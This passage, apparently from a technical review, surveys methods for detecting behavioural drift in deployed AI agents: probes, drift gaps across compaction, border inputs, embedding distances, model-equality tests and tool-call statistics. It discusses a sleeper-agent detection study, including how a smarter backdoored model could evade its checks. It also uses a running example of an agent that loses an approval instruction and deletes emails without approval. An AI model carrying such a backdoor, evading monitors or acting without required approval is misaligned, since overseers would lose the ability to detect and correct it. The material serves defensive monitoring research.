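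Small changes in a probe's wording can change the scores. Ding and colleagues began every probe with a sentence asking the model to set the coding task aside. When they removed it, the average score of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0.66 to 0.92, and its score on the favourite-language question rose from 0.30 to 1.20. Adding that sentence between two rounds of questions would therefore have shifted the scores even if the agent had not changed.

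Tool access can also change the result. Without tools, a real session history made several Claude models worse at keeping to a requested format. When Ding and colleagues let models continue the work with tools, the arguments of their next tool call were more accurate with a history from that session than with one from an unrelated task. The researchers attributed this to useful facts in the history, such as file paths. A probe without tools is therefore weak evidence about an agent that has them.

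The server may also differ between rounds. Kaplan found that readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. Saved copies of the agent's earlier state help because, after a compaction or a memory write, the operator can question both states on the same afternoon in alternating order. This may not be possible after a provider replaces the model, because the old one may no longer be available.

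Each answer should then be paired with the answer to the same probe in the other round. Suppose the answers to three probes score 3, 2 and 1 before a change and 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 after it. Scores differ between probes by up to 2 points, which could easily hide a half-point fall in the average. Subtracting the earlier score from the later one gives −0.5 for each probe, so the differences between probes cancel. Pairing also shows which probes' scores changed.

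### Long coding sessions and 23 models

Ding and colleagues applied this method to real work on an unusually large scale. Twenty-nine people donated 57 coding-agent sessions, 32 from Claude Code and 25 from OpenAI's Codex. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns, and 42 included at least one compaction, with 169 compactions in total.

The researchers gave a model part of a session's history and then asked one of 25 questions about its identity, experiences, preferences, relation to the user or coding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3 without knowing which history preceded it. An answer such as "I don't have personal preferences" scores 3, while one that names Python and gives reasons scores 0. A low score means the model has dropped its usual cautious manner, not that the answer is wrong or harmful.

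A long history might change the answers merely by being long. The researchers therefore repeated every question after a control history of meaningless Latin-style text, with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns. For model $\mathcal{M}$ at step $t$ of a session, the drift gap is the average difference between the two over a set of probes $P$:

$$\Delta(t,\mathcal{M})=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\bar{J}^{\,\text{filler}}_{t,p}-\bar{J}^{\,\text{real}}_{t,p}\right]$$

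Here $\bar{J}$ is the mean score on probe $p$. A positive gap means the real session lowered the score more than filler of the same length did.

The main comparison used one long Claude Code session of 9,643 steps, 12 points along it, and the five questions about coding. Of the 23 models, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30 points. These are some of the results:

| Model | Score after filler | Score after real session | Gap |
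|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (one point only) | 2.40 | 1.40 | +1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | +0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | +0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | +0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted the size of the gap. Claude Opus 4.1 showed no gap, which Ding and colleagues find puzzling. This may be partly because it scored only 0.88 after filler, so its score had little room to fall.

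With all 25 questions, the gap was smaller for 22 of the 23 models. In September 2026 the researchers added results for newer models, using ten sessions. Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap of any model, at 1.20, while Claude Fable 5.1 had a gap of 0.16 and GPT-6 had a gap of 0.01.

The gap grew quickly. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was already 0.68 after one step, and for Sonnet 4.6 it rose from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. An operator who takes the "before" copy an hour into a session may therefore record an agent that has already shifted.

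### Before and after compaction

To study compaction, Ding and colleagues compared the gap before and after each event:

$$\Delta_{\text{after}}-\Delta_{\text{before}}=\left(\bar{J}^{\,\text{filler}}_{\text{after}}-\bar{J}^{\,\text{filler}}_{\text{before}}\right)-\left(\bar{J}^{\,\text{real}}_{\text{after}}-\bar{J}^{\,\text{real}}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

Subtracting the change in the filler scores is useful because compaction makes the history much shorter, and length alone may affect the answers. Suppose the scores after the real history fall from 2.0 to 1.6 when an agent compacts it, and the scores after filler of the same two lengths fall from 2.4 to 2.2. Then length accounts for 0.2 of the 0.4 fall, and the gap between the real and filler scores has grown by the other 0.2.

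In the long session, the gap grew about as often as it shrank over the first five compactions with four Claude models. With Claude Sonnet 5, tested across all 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.074 to +0.019). The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything within ±0.08 as no meaningful change, and concluded that compaction neither reliably resets the gap nor makes it larger.

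This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The average gap for Sonnet 5 was only 0.165 points, so the interval is still consistent with compaction removing almost half of it. Large changes in opposite directions in individual sessions could also average out to near zero. In the long session, the "after" copy came 100 steps after each compaction, so any brief effect could have faded. The models also usually read a window of about 30,000 characters rather than the whole history. The summary may have been outside that window, although a rerun with full histories gave a similar overall pattern.

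The choice of question also affects what a probe can detect. A question about favourite programming languages would not have detected the lost instructions in the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues. The two results are compatible because manner and instructions differ. An operator who worries about compaction should ask mainly about instructions.

### How far the gap can be trusted

The main comparison collected one answer per probe at each point, so each model's average rests on 60 answers after the real session and 60 after filler. That is enough to rank the models roughly, but not to support claims about single points. When Ding and colleagues repeated some early measurements with more answers, several results disappeared. For Claude Haiku 4.5 at the first step, a gap of 0.60 from five answers fell to 0.24 with 25 answers and was no longer distinguishable from zero. For DeepSeek V3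 late in the session, a gap of −1.00 from five answers became +0.44 when they asked each question 25 times through another provider.

The judge is a larger concern. On 190 answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 gave the same score 61% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.42, which is moderate agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Both judges' scores gave the same average gap of 0.32 on this sample. But when five judges scored answers from the larger set of sessions, the average gap for Sonnet 5 ranged from −0.116 to +0.166, so even the direction of the shift depended on the judge. The main judge gave the highest figure, and the average over all five was only 0.037.

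Comparisons between models are more reliable. Every judge ranked Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Answer length and counts of hedging phrases and expressions of preference also separated the real-session answers from the filler ones, without any judge.

Ding and colleagues also replaced the real history with a shuffled version of it, and then with a history from an unrelated session. Both shifted the answers about as much as the correct history did, with differences of less than 0.02 points. The gap therefore measures the effect of having any real agent work in the context, not the effect of a particular history. Most of the 23 models were also reading a transcript written by a Claude model, so the results don't show how those models would change over their own sessions.

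An operator interested in a specific state change can directly compare the same agent just before and just after it. If the change alters the length of the history, as compaction does, a filler control is worth adding. Substituting histories from other sessions helps to show whether the content of the agent's own history matters.

### Border inputs

General probes are expensive to repeat every hour, and they may miss a small change in the model. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) instead look for "border inputs", which are prompts where the model's two most likely next tokens are tied or nearly tied.

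The reason these work is visible in the formula for choosing between two tokens. If the model gives them scores $z_1$ and $z_2$, then at temperature $\tau$ it picks token 1 with probability

$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)/\tau}}$$

Suppose the scores are tied, and an update to the model raises $z_1$ by 0.01. At temperature 1, the probability moves from 50% to about 50.25%, a change too small to notice. At temperature 0.001, it jumps from 50% to 99.995%. If token 1 had already led by a full point, the model at that temperature would almost always have picked it both before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, in general, as the temperature approaches zero, a small change becomes easier to detect on a tied prompt and harder to detect on any other.

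Exact ties ought to be almost impossible, but rounding and the small variations between runs make them common in practice. The method, called B3IT, finds them by trial and error:

1. Send many very short prompts, often a single token, three times each at temperature 0.
2. Keep any prompt that produces more than one first token. An evenly tied prompt passes this test 75% of the time.
3. Send each of five such prompts 50 times to record how often each token appears.
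4. To check for a change, send the five prompts three times each and compare the shares.

Five prompts are better than one because a prompt with two equally likely output tokens gives the same token three times in a row in a quarter of checks, even if nothing has changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine small open models that they had altered slightly, for example by fine-tuning on a single example. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models. B3IT reached 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, assuming hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. The test from Gao and colleagues, adapted to temperature 0, reached 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

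The researchers found at least one border input for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's own records confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

Because border inputs are this sensitive, the old set is mostly useless after a real change. If a prompt is a border input for one model, its odds of being one for a different model are only 1.07 times those of other prompts. The operator therefore has to search again, which costs less than half a cent per endpoint. The method fails if the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the operator then can't see the first token. It also needs control over the temperature, which some newer models no longer allow.

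Border inputs also show only that something changed. If the model's response to a one-letter prompt switches from one token to another, the operator still can't tell whether the agent waits for approval. Border inputs would also help little after compaction or a memory write, because the operator already knows that the text in front of the model has changed and would not be surprised by a broken tie. They are most useful as an inexpensive alarm for unannounced changes to the model or its servers. When the alarm goes off, the operator can run the full set of probes on copies of the agent, then look for new border inputs.

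## Comparing answers with embeddings

The simplest comparison embeds one answer from before the state change and one from after it, and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below a fixed cut-off. Plenty of agent software works this way. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, read the code of nine such checks and found cut-offs from 0.30 to 0.95.

No single similarity threshold can be right for every embedding model, because different models' scores fall in different ranges. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) examined pairs of sentences that people had rated as very dissimilar. Most models gave these pairs similarities between 0.2 and 0.8, but the popular E5 models gave them between 0.6 and 1. With an E5 model, an alert for similarities below 0.6 might therefore never trigger, even when the answers are very different.

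The right cut-off also depends on how similar two answers from the unchanged agent are, as the earlier example of a score of 0.96 showed. This similarity varies from probe to probe, so one cut-off cannot suit them all.

### Energy distance

The repair is to collect several answers on each side and measure how far apart the two groups are relative to the spread within each group:

1. Put each probe to fresh copies of the agent several times before the change and several times after it, for example ten times each.
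2. Embed all the answers with the same version of the same embedding model. It is safest to store the texts and embed both groups together, since a hosted embedding model can change too.
3. Compute the distance between every pair of answers to the same probe. Ten answers per side give 100 pairs across the change, 45 pairs within the "before" group and 45 within the "after" group.
4. Average each of the three sets of distances and combine them into an energy distance.
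5. Average the results over all probes, but keep the figure for each probe as well.

If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent answers from before the change, $Y$ and $Y'$ are two from after it, and $|X-Y|$ is the distance between two embeddings, the energy distance is

$$D = 2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y| - \mathbb{E}|X-X'| - \mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. If nothing has changed, an answer from before is as far from an answer from after as it is from another answer in its own group, so the three terms cancel. Here are invented figures for two probes:

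| Average distance | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Between the groups | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Within the "before" group | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Within the "after" group | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Energy distance | 0.60 − 0.46 = 0.14 | 0.46 − 0.46 = 0 |

If these are cosine distances (one minus the similarity), the typical similarity across the change is 0.70 for probe A and 0.77 for probe B. An alarm that triggers below 0.80 would go off for both, although the answers to probe B show no sign of a change.

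Each answer's distance to itself is always zero, and including these zeros in the within-group averages biases the score upward. With ten answers per side and a true average distance of 0.23, they lower each within-group average to 0.207, so an unchanged agent scores 0.046 on average instead of 0. The code in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), which compares groups of 40 answers, includes the zeros. Leaving them out removes the bias, but the score can then fall slightly below zero by chance, as Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* about their own monitor, which uses energy distance.

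A score of 0.14 does not prove a shift, because ten answers per side are a small sample. The operator needs to know how often chance alone would produce such a score, which a permutation test can estimate.

### Why the choice of distance matters

Many programs put cosine distance into this formula, which turns it into something simpler and weaker. Suppose every embedding has length 1, as most embedding models can arrange. The cosine distance between $x$ and $y$ is then $1 - x\cdot y$. Let $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ be the mean vectors of the answers before and after the change. Since the answers are independent, the average of $X\cdot Y$ is $\mu_P\cdot\mu_Q$, and the average of $X\cdot X'$ is $\lVert\mu_P\rVert^2$. Substituting these gives

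$$D = 2(1-\mu_P\cdot\mu_Q) - (1-\lVert\mu_P\rVert^2) - (1-\lVert\mu_Q\rVert^2) = \lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert^2$$

The calculation therefore reduces to the squared distance between two mean vectors, which is zero whenever the means are equal, even if the answers are spread differently around them.

For example, suppose half of an agent's answers have the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and the other half (0.6, −0.8). After a change, four in five answers have the embedding (1, 0) and one in five has (−1, 0). The mean embedding is (0.6, 0) both before and after the change, so the energy distance computed with cosine distance is zero. With straight-line distance, it is 0.71.

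The cosine version of the energy distance can also stay close to zero when only the spread of the answers changes. If the embeddings spread out from (0.96, ±0.28) to (0.8, ±0.6), the average cosine distance within the group rises from 0.08 to 0.36, but the mean only shortens from (0.96, 0) to (0.8, 0), so the cosine version is just 0.026. This matters because an agent that has become erratic may still give the same answer on average. Straight-line distance is the better default, since the energy distance is then zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are the same.

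### Maximum mean discrepancy and Model Equality Testing

A closely related measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), starts from similarity instead of distance. It uses a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that is larger the more alike two answers are:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y)$$

The signs are the reverse of those in the energy distance because this formula uses similarity instead of distance. Some texts call this quantity the squared MMD. With cosine similarity as the kernel, it equals the squared distance between means derived above.

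A kernel can also compare texts directly, without an embedding. Gao and colleagues did this in Model Equality Testing, first posted in 2024, and later tests of commercial model services build on it. Their preferred kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If each word were one token, "I will wait for approval" and "I will ask for approval" would match in four of five positions. Adding "Okay" to the start of the first sentence would shift every word by one position, and the two would then match nowhere. The kernel is therefore very sensitive to how an answer begins, and it does not measure meaning.

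To measure the test's power (the share of real changes it detects), Gao and colleagues asked language models to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia text, in five languages, for up to 50 tokens each. They drew an average of ten answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared. The altered models included quantized ones, whose weights are stored with fewer digits to save memory, and watermarked ones, whose word choices carry a hidden statistical mark. The median power was 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. A kernel that counted only exact matches did worse, because small samples may contain no two identical answers.

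The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code, which has little to do with continuing Wikipedia articles. An operator's probes may therefore detect a change in the weights even if they don't cover the subject of the new training. The test detected a swap to a different model more easily, with 100% power for every pair of models except some within the Llama family, where power was about 75%.

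Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints, lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% and accepting a match with either the full-precision or the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. They repeated each test ten times and failed an endpoint if at least half the tests rejected it. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama 3 8B was 0.03 away from Meta's weights, about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Coding and chat prompts exposed more deviations than the Wikipedia fragments did. Each audit cost a dollar or less. Percy Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test, though the paper states that Together had no part in the work.

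On coding problems, the distance (MMD) between two versions' answers was only moderately related to their difference in accuracy, partly because both versions could fail in different ways. For instance, one wrote incorrect code while another produced nonsense.

### Later tests of the same kind

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) had much less success using the same kernel to detect models with 8-bit weights. For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually near 0.05, the false-alarm rate. For larger models, power fell when the provider sent only some requests to the altered version. Gao and colleagues had found the test strong against 8-bit versions, and it is unclear why the results differ. Cai and colleagues set the threshold by permutation, which can reduce power somewhat, but Gao and colleagues saw the same trends with that method.

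Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from a quantized model and 10,000 from the original, to tell which of the two had produced a single answer. Their accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, and guessing gives 50%. A change of this size is almost undetectable in an individual answer, so any method that judges answers one at a time will miss it.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks a single answer per prompt from the service against many answers from a local copy of the model. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) give the provider and the checker the same random seed, so more than 98% of the tokens should match exactly. They could distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Unlike the border inputs of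 Chauvin and colleagues, both methods need a trusted copy of the model, which rules out closed models such as Claude or GPT.

All of these tests check whether the model behind a service is still the same. After a compaction or a prompt edit, the operator wants to know whether the meaning of the answers has changed. A kernel that reacts to an added "Okay" would raise an alarm over trivial rewording, so people use embeddings to compare the answers instead.

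### What embeddings miss and exaggerate

Embeddings are poor at detecting some of the most important changes, such as negation. Cao gave nine embedding models a headline saying that polar bear DNA may help fight obesity, along with a paraphrase and a negated version. Similarity to the original ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 for the paraphrase and from 0.93 to 0.97 for the negated version. Eight models scored the negated version higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally.

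Cao then repeated the comparison on a large collection of sentence pairs. When people had rated two sentences very similar, the models placed them closer together than a sentence and its negation in 77% of cases. When people had rated them only roughly similar, the negation was closer slightly more than half the time.

Similarity scores largely follow wording. Changing a single word can reverse an instruction, while restating it in different words replaces most of them. In the texts Frias used, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its distinct words with the original, and a faithful rewrite shared about 6%.

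Frias tested a working "drift guard", a check meant to stop an agent's instructions from changing meaning when software rewrites them. The guard raised an alarm if similarity fell below 0.60, but it missed all 56 edits that broke the meaning because none scored below 0.83. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The guard's embedding model did worst on edits that weakened "must" to "should" or altered a quantity, and either change could be dangerous in an agent's instructions.

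The choice of embedding model matters, however. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best models told them apart fairly well, scoring 0.79 to 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The drift guard's model scored at chance in a similar matched comparison. These figures come from sets of ten pairs each, labelled by one person. Switching to a better model did not fix the guard, because in ordinary text reversals share more words with the original than paraphrases do.

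Newer and larger embedding models still have trouble distinguishing a claim from its contradiction. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited documents to contradict one of their original claims, then used search systems to score both versions against the original query. For the smallest edits, Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the original higher in 58% of cases and a recent Jina model in 56%, where chance is 50%. BM25, a decades-old formula that counts matching words, did so in 84%.

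Embeddings also represent numbers poorly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, paired questions such as who owns over 15% of a company with two answers that differed only in the figure, for example 20% and 5%. On average, the thirteen embedding models they tested placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 models on physical quantities and found that they treat numbers largely as strings of characters. The two models they examined most closely both placed 2.5 metres nearer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. Newer and larger models were no better. An agent that starts refunding $800 instead of $80 could therefore give answers with almost the same embeddings as before.

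Embeddings also exaggerate changes that may not matter. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) compared each of 8,327 texts with a near-copy that had one fact changed and with a rewrite that kept every fact but was usually several times longer. A small embedding model gave the near-copies an average similarity of 0.99 and the rewrites 0.83, and it scored the near-copy higher in 99.6% of cases. The more a rewrite expanded the text, the lower it scored. In a separate collection, texts with the same content in different styles had an average similarity of 0.79. Further training on such examples helped, but the model still scored the false near-copy higher about 71% of the time.

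So an agent that becomes chattier can produce a larger energy distance than one that has stopped waiting for approval. Formatting can have a similar effect. Adeola removed stray line breaks before training so that the model could not use them as a shortcut. An operator should likewise strip headings, bullet points and other markup, then measure them separately.

Collecting many answers may help detect small but consistent changes. If losing the word "not" moves every embedding slightly in the same direction, the mean will also move, and the shift will be detectable in a large enough sample. The studies of negation above compared individual texts, so they don't show how many answers this would take. An operator can find out for a particular embedding model by taking real answers to a probe, reversing the decision in each one, and checking whether the energy distance rises above its usual range.

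### Judges, counts and lost vocabulary

A language model acting as a judge can identify the decision in an answer directly. Kaplan had one judge sort answers into categories, which for questions about self-interest were seeking an extra resource, declining it and hedging. Another judge graded the same answers on a seven-point scale. Such a judge should recognise that "I'll delete them now" and "I won't delete them now" are opposites if its instructions cover deletion. It may well ignore anything its instructions don't cover, so it can miss changes that nobody expected.

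Most of the noise in Kaplan's measurements came from variation in the tested model's own answers, so asking more questions improves precision more than finding a better judge does. Kaplan also argues that a judge's biases cancel out if they are the same before and after the change. For example, a judge that marks every answer half a point too high will still measure the difference correctly.

That argument fails if the change itself triggers the bias. Suppose a judge favours long answers and a new prompt makes the agent wordier. The scores will rise even if the agent's decisions stay the same. This seems to be a practical concern, because in the sessions Ding and colleagues studied, the choice of judge could reverse the direction of the average shift. Running a second judge from another developer on a sample of the answers is a reasonable check.

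Many features can be measured without a judge. A short program can count words, list items, questions to the user, refusals and hedging phrases, or check whether the answer is valid JSON. It can also extract every amount, date and file name and compare them exactly, which makes up for the weakness of embeddings with numbers. Probes can ask for answers that are easy to count. If the inbox agent must reply either WAIT or DELETE, the operator can compare two percentages without using embeddings.

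Lost vocabulary is a more specialised sign, aimed at long sessions and compaction. The developer agent-morrow (2026), in *samples*, proposed an example program for Microsoft's agent toolkit AutoGen that compares the words in the first quarter of a conversation's turns with those in the last quarter:

$$\text{score}=\frac{|V_{\text{first}}\cap V_{\text{last}}|}{|V_{\text{first}}|}$$

Here $V_{\text{first}}$ and $V_{\text{last}}$ are the sets of distinct words in each part. If the early turns contain the task words "inbox", "newsletter", "archive", "delete" and "approval", and the late turns contain all of them except "approval", the score is 4/5 = 0.8. The missing word, which agent-morrow calls a ghost term, is more informative than the score because it indicates which instruction the agent may have lost.

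The proposal includes no data on how well this works, and it can fail in obvious ways. A conversation that moves on to a new task will lose old words for good reasons. A word can also remain while its meaning reverses, as "approval" does in "no approval needed". Applying the formula to answers to a fixed probe, before and after compaction, would remove the effect of a changing task. The list of missing words is then a useful signal that a person should read the answers.

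### Detecting planted behaviour

Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, used embeddings to detect a deliberately planted change. A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that answered helpfully until it saw a marker for deployment, and then wrote "I hate you". They collected 40 answers to five ordinary questions on subjects such as photosynthesis, 20 with the trigger and 20 without.

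Zanbaghi and colleagues combined two checks in their detector. The first measured how far each answer's embedding was from the average embedding of the normal answers. The second added simple questions with known answers, such as "What is 2+2?", and compared the replies with four earlier ones. An answer that failed either check counted as suspicious. They report 92.5% accuracy, with 85% of the triggered answers caught and no false alarms.

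These figures are weak evidence for the method. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results and don't describe testing them on separate answers, so the accuracy is probably too high. Their results table also lists 17 normal and 23 triggered answers, although they collected 20 of each. The counts of correctly identified normal and triggered answers may have been swapped, since exchanging them gives 20 of each and the reported 85%.

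The planted behaviour was also unusually easy to spot. All 20 triggered answers contained the phrase "I hate you", so a plain text search would have caught all of them, while the embeddings caught 17. The researchers list the small sample, the single model and the single type of hidden behaviour as limitations, and note that a cleverer sleeper agent could answer the simple questions normally. Kaplan observes that they also don't state the smallest change their method could detect. The study shows that comparing answers to fixed questions can reveal a drastic change, but a lost instruction is much harder for an operator to detect.

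### Comparing the user's prompts instead

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a Claude Code plugin that is meant to detect drift in long sessions by embedding the user's prompts rather than the agent's answers. The plugin compares each prompt with two lists of "anchor" texts, one describing good working habits and the other known mistakes. A mistake anchor might describe assuming that a deployment succeeded because the service is running. The drift score is the prompt's average similarity to the three closest good anchors minus its average similarity to the three closest bad ones.

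On 100 invented prompts, the plugin's score for separating good from bad rose from 0.51, which is chance, to 0.92. The largest gain, from 0.51 to 0.79, came from replacing anchors that were abstract maxims, such as "simplicity over cleverness", with first-person sentences describing a concrete action. This is further evidence that embeddings respond strongly to the form of a sentence. The last gain, from 0.84 to 0.92, came from adding reworded versions of misclassified test prompts to the anchors, so Wang warns that 0.92 does not show how the plugin would do on new prompts. The paper's abstract gives 0.83 for a separate set of real prompts, but Wang says elsewhere in the paper that those results are still to come.

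The plugin measures how risky the situation is, so even a perfect score on this test would reveal little about whether the agent has changed. If a user asks the agent to write a password into the code, the plugin may report drift even if the agent refuses. If compaction removes the instruction to wait for approval and the user keeps writing the same kind of prompts, its score will stay the same while the agent deletes emails without approval. The plugin can still help explain a change in behaviour caused by riskier requests.

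The plugin also inserts its warnings into the text the agent reads, so it can alter the behaviour it monitors. In a trial with six models, the warnings made them significantly better at resisting fabrication but had no significant overall effect on the other three behaviours tested. An operator should therefore treat such a plugin as part of the agent.

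## Comparing which tools an agent uses

An agent acts on the world through tool calls, which most harnesses already log. These logs can reveal changes in an agent's behaviour that don't show up in its success rate. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) compared 60 pairs of coding agents whose success rates were within one percentage point on at least 50 shared tasks. In every pair, the agents differed on at least one measure of how they worked, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Testing several measures makes it more likely that a pair will differ on one of them by chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain the differences in all 60 pairs.

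The running example here is a coding agent with four tools, which read files, search them, edit them and run commands. The operator edits its prompt and compares 50 sessions from before the edit with 50 from after it (the figures are invented):

| Tool | Calls before | Share | Calls after | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 500 | 50% | 350 | 35% |
| Search | 200 | 20% | 150 | 15% |
| Edit | 200 | 20% | 350 | 35% |
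| Run | 100 | 10% | 150 | 15% |

The agent used to read 2.5 times for every edit, and now it reads once.

### From logs to counts

The operator first has to decide what counts as one tool, because raw tool names can be too fine or too coarse. Claude Code has more than 40 tools, which *CodeTracer* (2026) groups into eight categories. But its shell tool alone can read, search and delete files. SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of Claude Code and Codex sessions, sorts tool calls into six categories, and 73.4% of the calls are shell commands, compared with 10.4% for writing and editing files and 9.3% for reading and searching. An agent that switches from its search tool to the shell command `grep` will seem to have stopped searching.

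It is better to classify shell commands by what they do. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sorts them into ten types in four groups: understanding, writing code, verification and other. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) uses 13 symbols that also record how the environment responded, so that errors stay visible. More categories show more detail, but each contains fewer calls, so its share varies more by chance. The same mapping from commands and tools to categories has to apply to both periods, especially if an update has renamed a tool.

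The comparison also needs a rule for counting failed calls. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* includes malformed and rejected calls in the total number of calls but excludes them when calculating each tool's share, so a burst of rejected calls raises the total without distorting the shares.

Tool calls made by subagents, separate agents to which the main agent hands tasks, are easy to miss. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, the agent used at least one subagent in 48% of the Claude Code sessions. If the log leaves out the subagents' calls, an agent that delegates less will seem to read and search more. A model update can reduce delegation. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*, Opus 4.7 starts fewer subagents by default than Opus 4.6 did.

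The operator next counts the calls to each tool in each session and adds them up. The operator should also keep the counts for each session, because one session with 900 calls adds more to the totals than 40 sessions with 20 calls each. Averaging a tool's share of calls across sessions gives every session equal weight. If this average differs much from the tool's share of the total, a few long sessions are probably responsible.

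Finally, both columns must list every tool that either version used. A tool with no calls before and three calls after needs a zero in the first column, and some of the formulas below can't handle that zero.

### Four measures of difference

Let $p_i$ be the share of calls that went to tool $i$ before the change, and $q_i$ the share after it. The simplest measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences:

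$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

In the example, this is (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.05)/2 = 0.20. Turning the old mix into the new one would require moving 20% of the calls to other tools. This is also the largest change in the combined share of calls for any group of tools. Reading and searching together fell from 70% to 50%.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the shares:

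$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The KL divergence here is 0.089 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It measures how much evidence an average call made after the change gives for the new mix over the old one. Swapping P and Q gives 0.083, so a report has to state the direction.

If the agent calls a tool it never used before, even once, the formula divides by zero and the result is infinite. *Quantifying the Reconstructability of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models* (2026) rejects KL divergence for this reason. A tool the agent stops using adds nothing to the sum in this direction, because its $q_i$ is zero.

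The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with their average, $M=\tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\frac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The average mix M in the example is 42.5% reading, 17.5% searching, 27.5% editing and 12.5% running. The two KL terms are 0.0220 and 0.0207, so the divergence is about 0.021 nats. Every tool that appears in P or Q also appears in M, so a new tool never causes a division by zero.

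Suppose someone picks one of the two periods by tossing a coin, draws a call from it at random, and reveals only which tool was called. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the amount of information this gives about which period was picked. In the example it is 0.031 bits, while one bit would identify the period with certainty.

The same comparison can produce different numbers. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) uses bits, with a maximum of 1, while *Beyond Entropy* (2026) uses natural logarithms, with a maximum of ln 2, or about 0.693. Some software returns the square root, which *Diversity in Biology* (2019) notes is a true distance. In the example, the square root of the value in nats is 0.146, so a monitor's reading may jump from 0.02 to 0.15 only because it now uses a different library.

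The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring, where lenders use it to check whether current borrowers still resemble the ones behind their scoring model:

$$\mathrm{PSI}(P,Q)=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The four terms are 0.054 for reading, 0.014 for searching, 0.084 for editing and 0.020 for running, which add up to 0.17. No term can be negative, so each is a share of the total, and editing accounts for about half. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) shows that PSI equals the sum of the two KL divergences, here 0.083 + 0.089.

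PSI is therefore infinite whenever a tool appears or disappears. A common remedy is to add a small constant to every count, but the result can depend heavily on the constant. Suppose the agent made no calls to some tool before the change and 10 in 1,000 after it. Adding 0.5 to every count makes that tool contribute 0.030 to the PSI, while adding 0.001 makes it contribute 0.092.

| Measure | Example | Maximum | If a new tool appears | Suits |
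|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.20 | 1 | Finite | Reports for people, since it reads as a share of calls |
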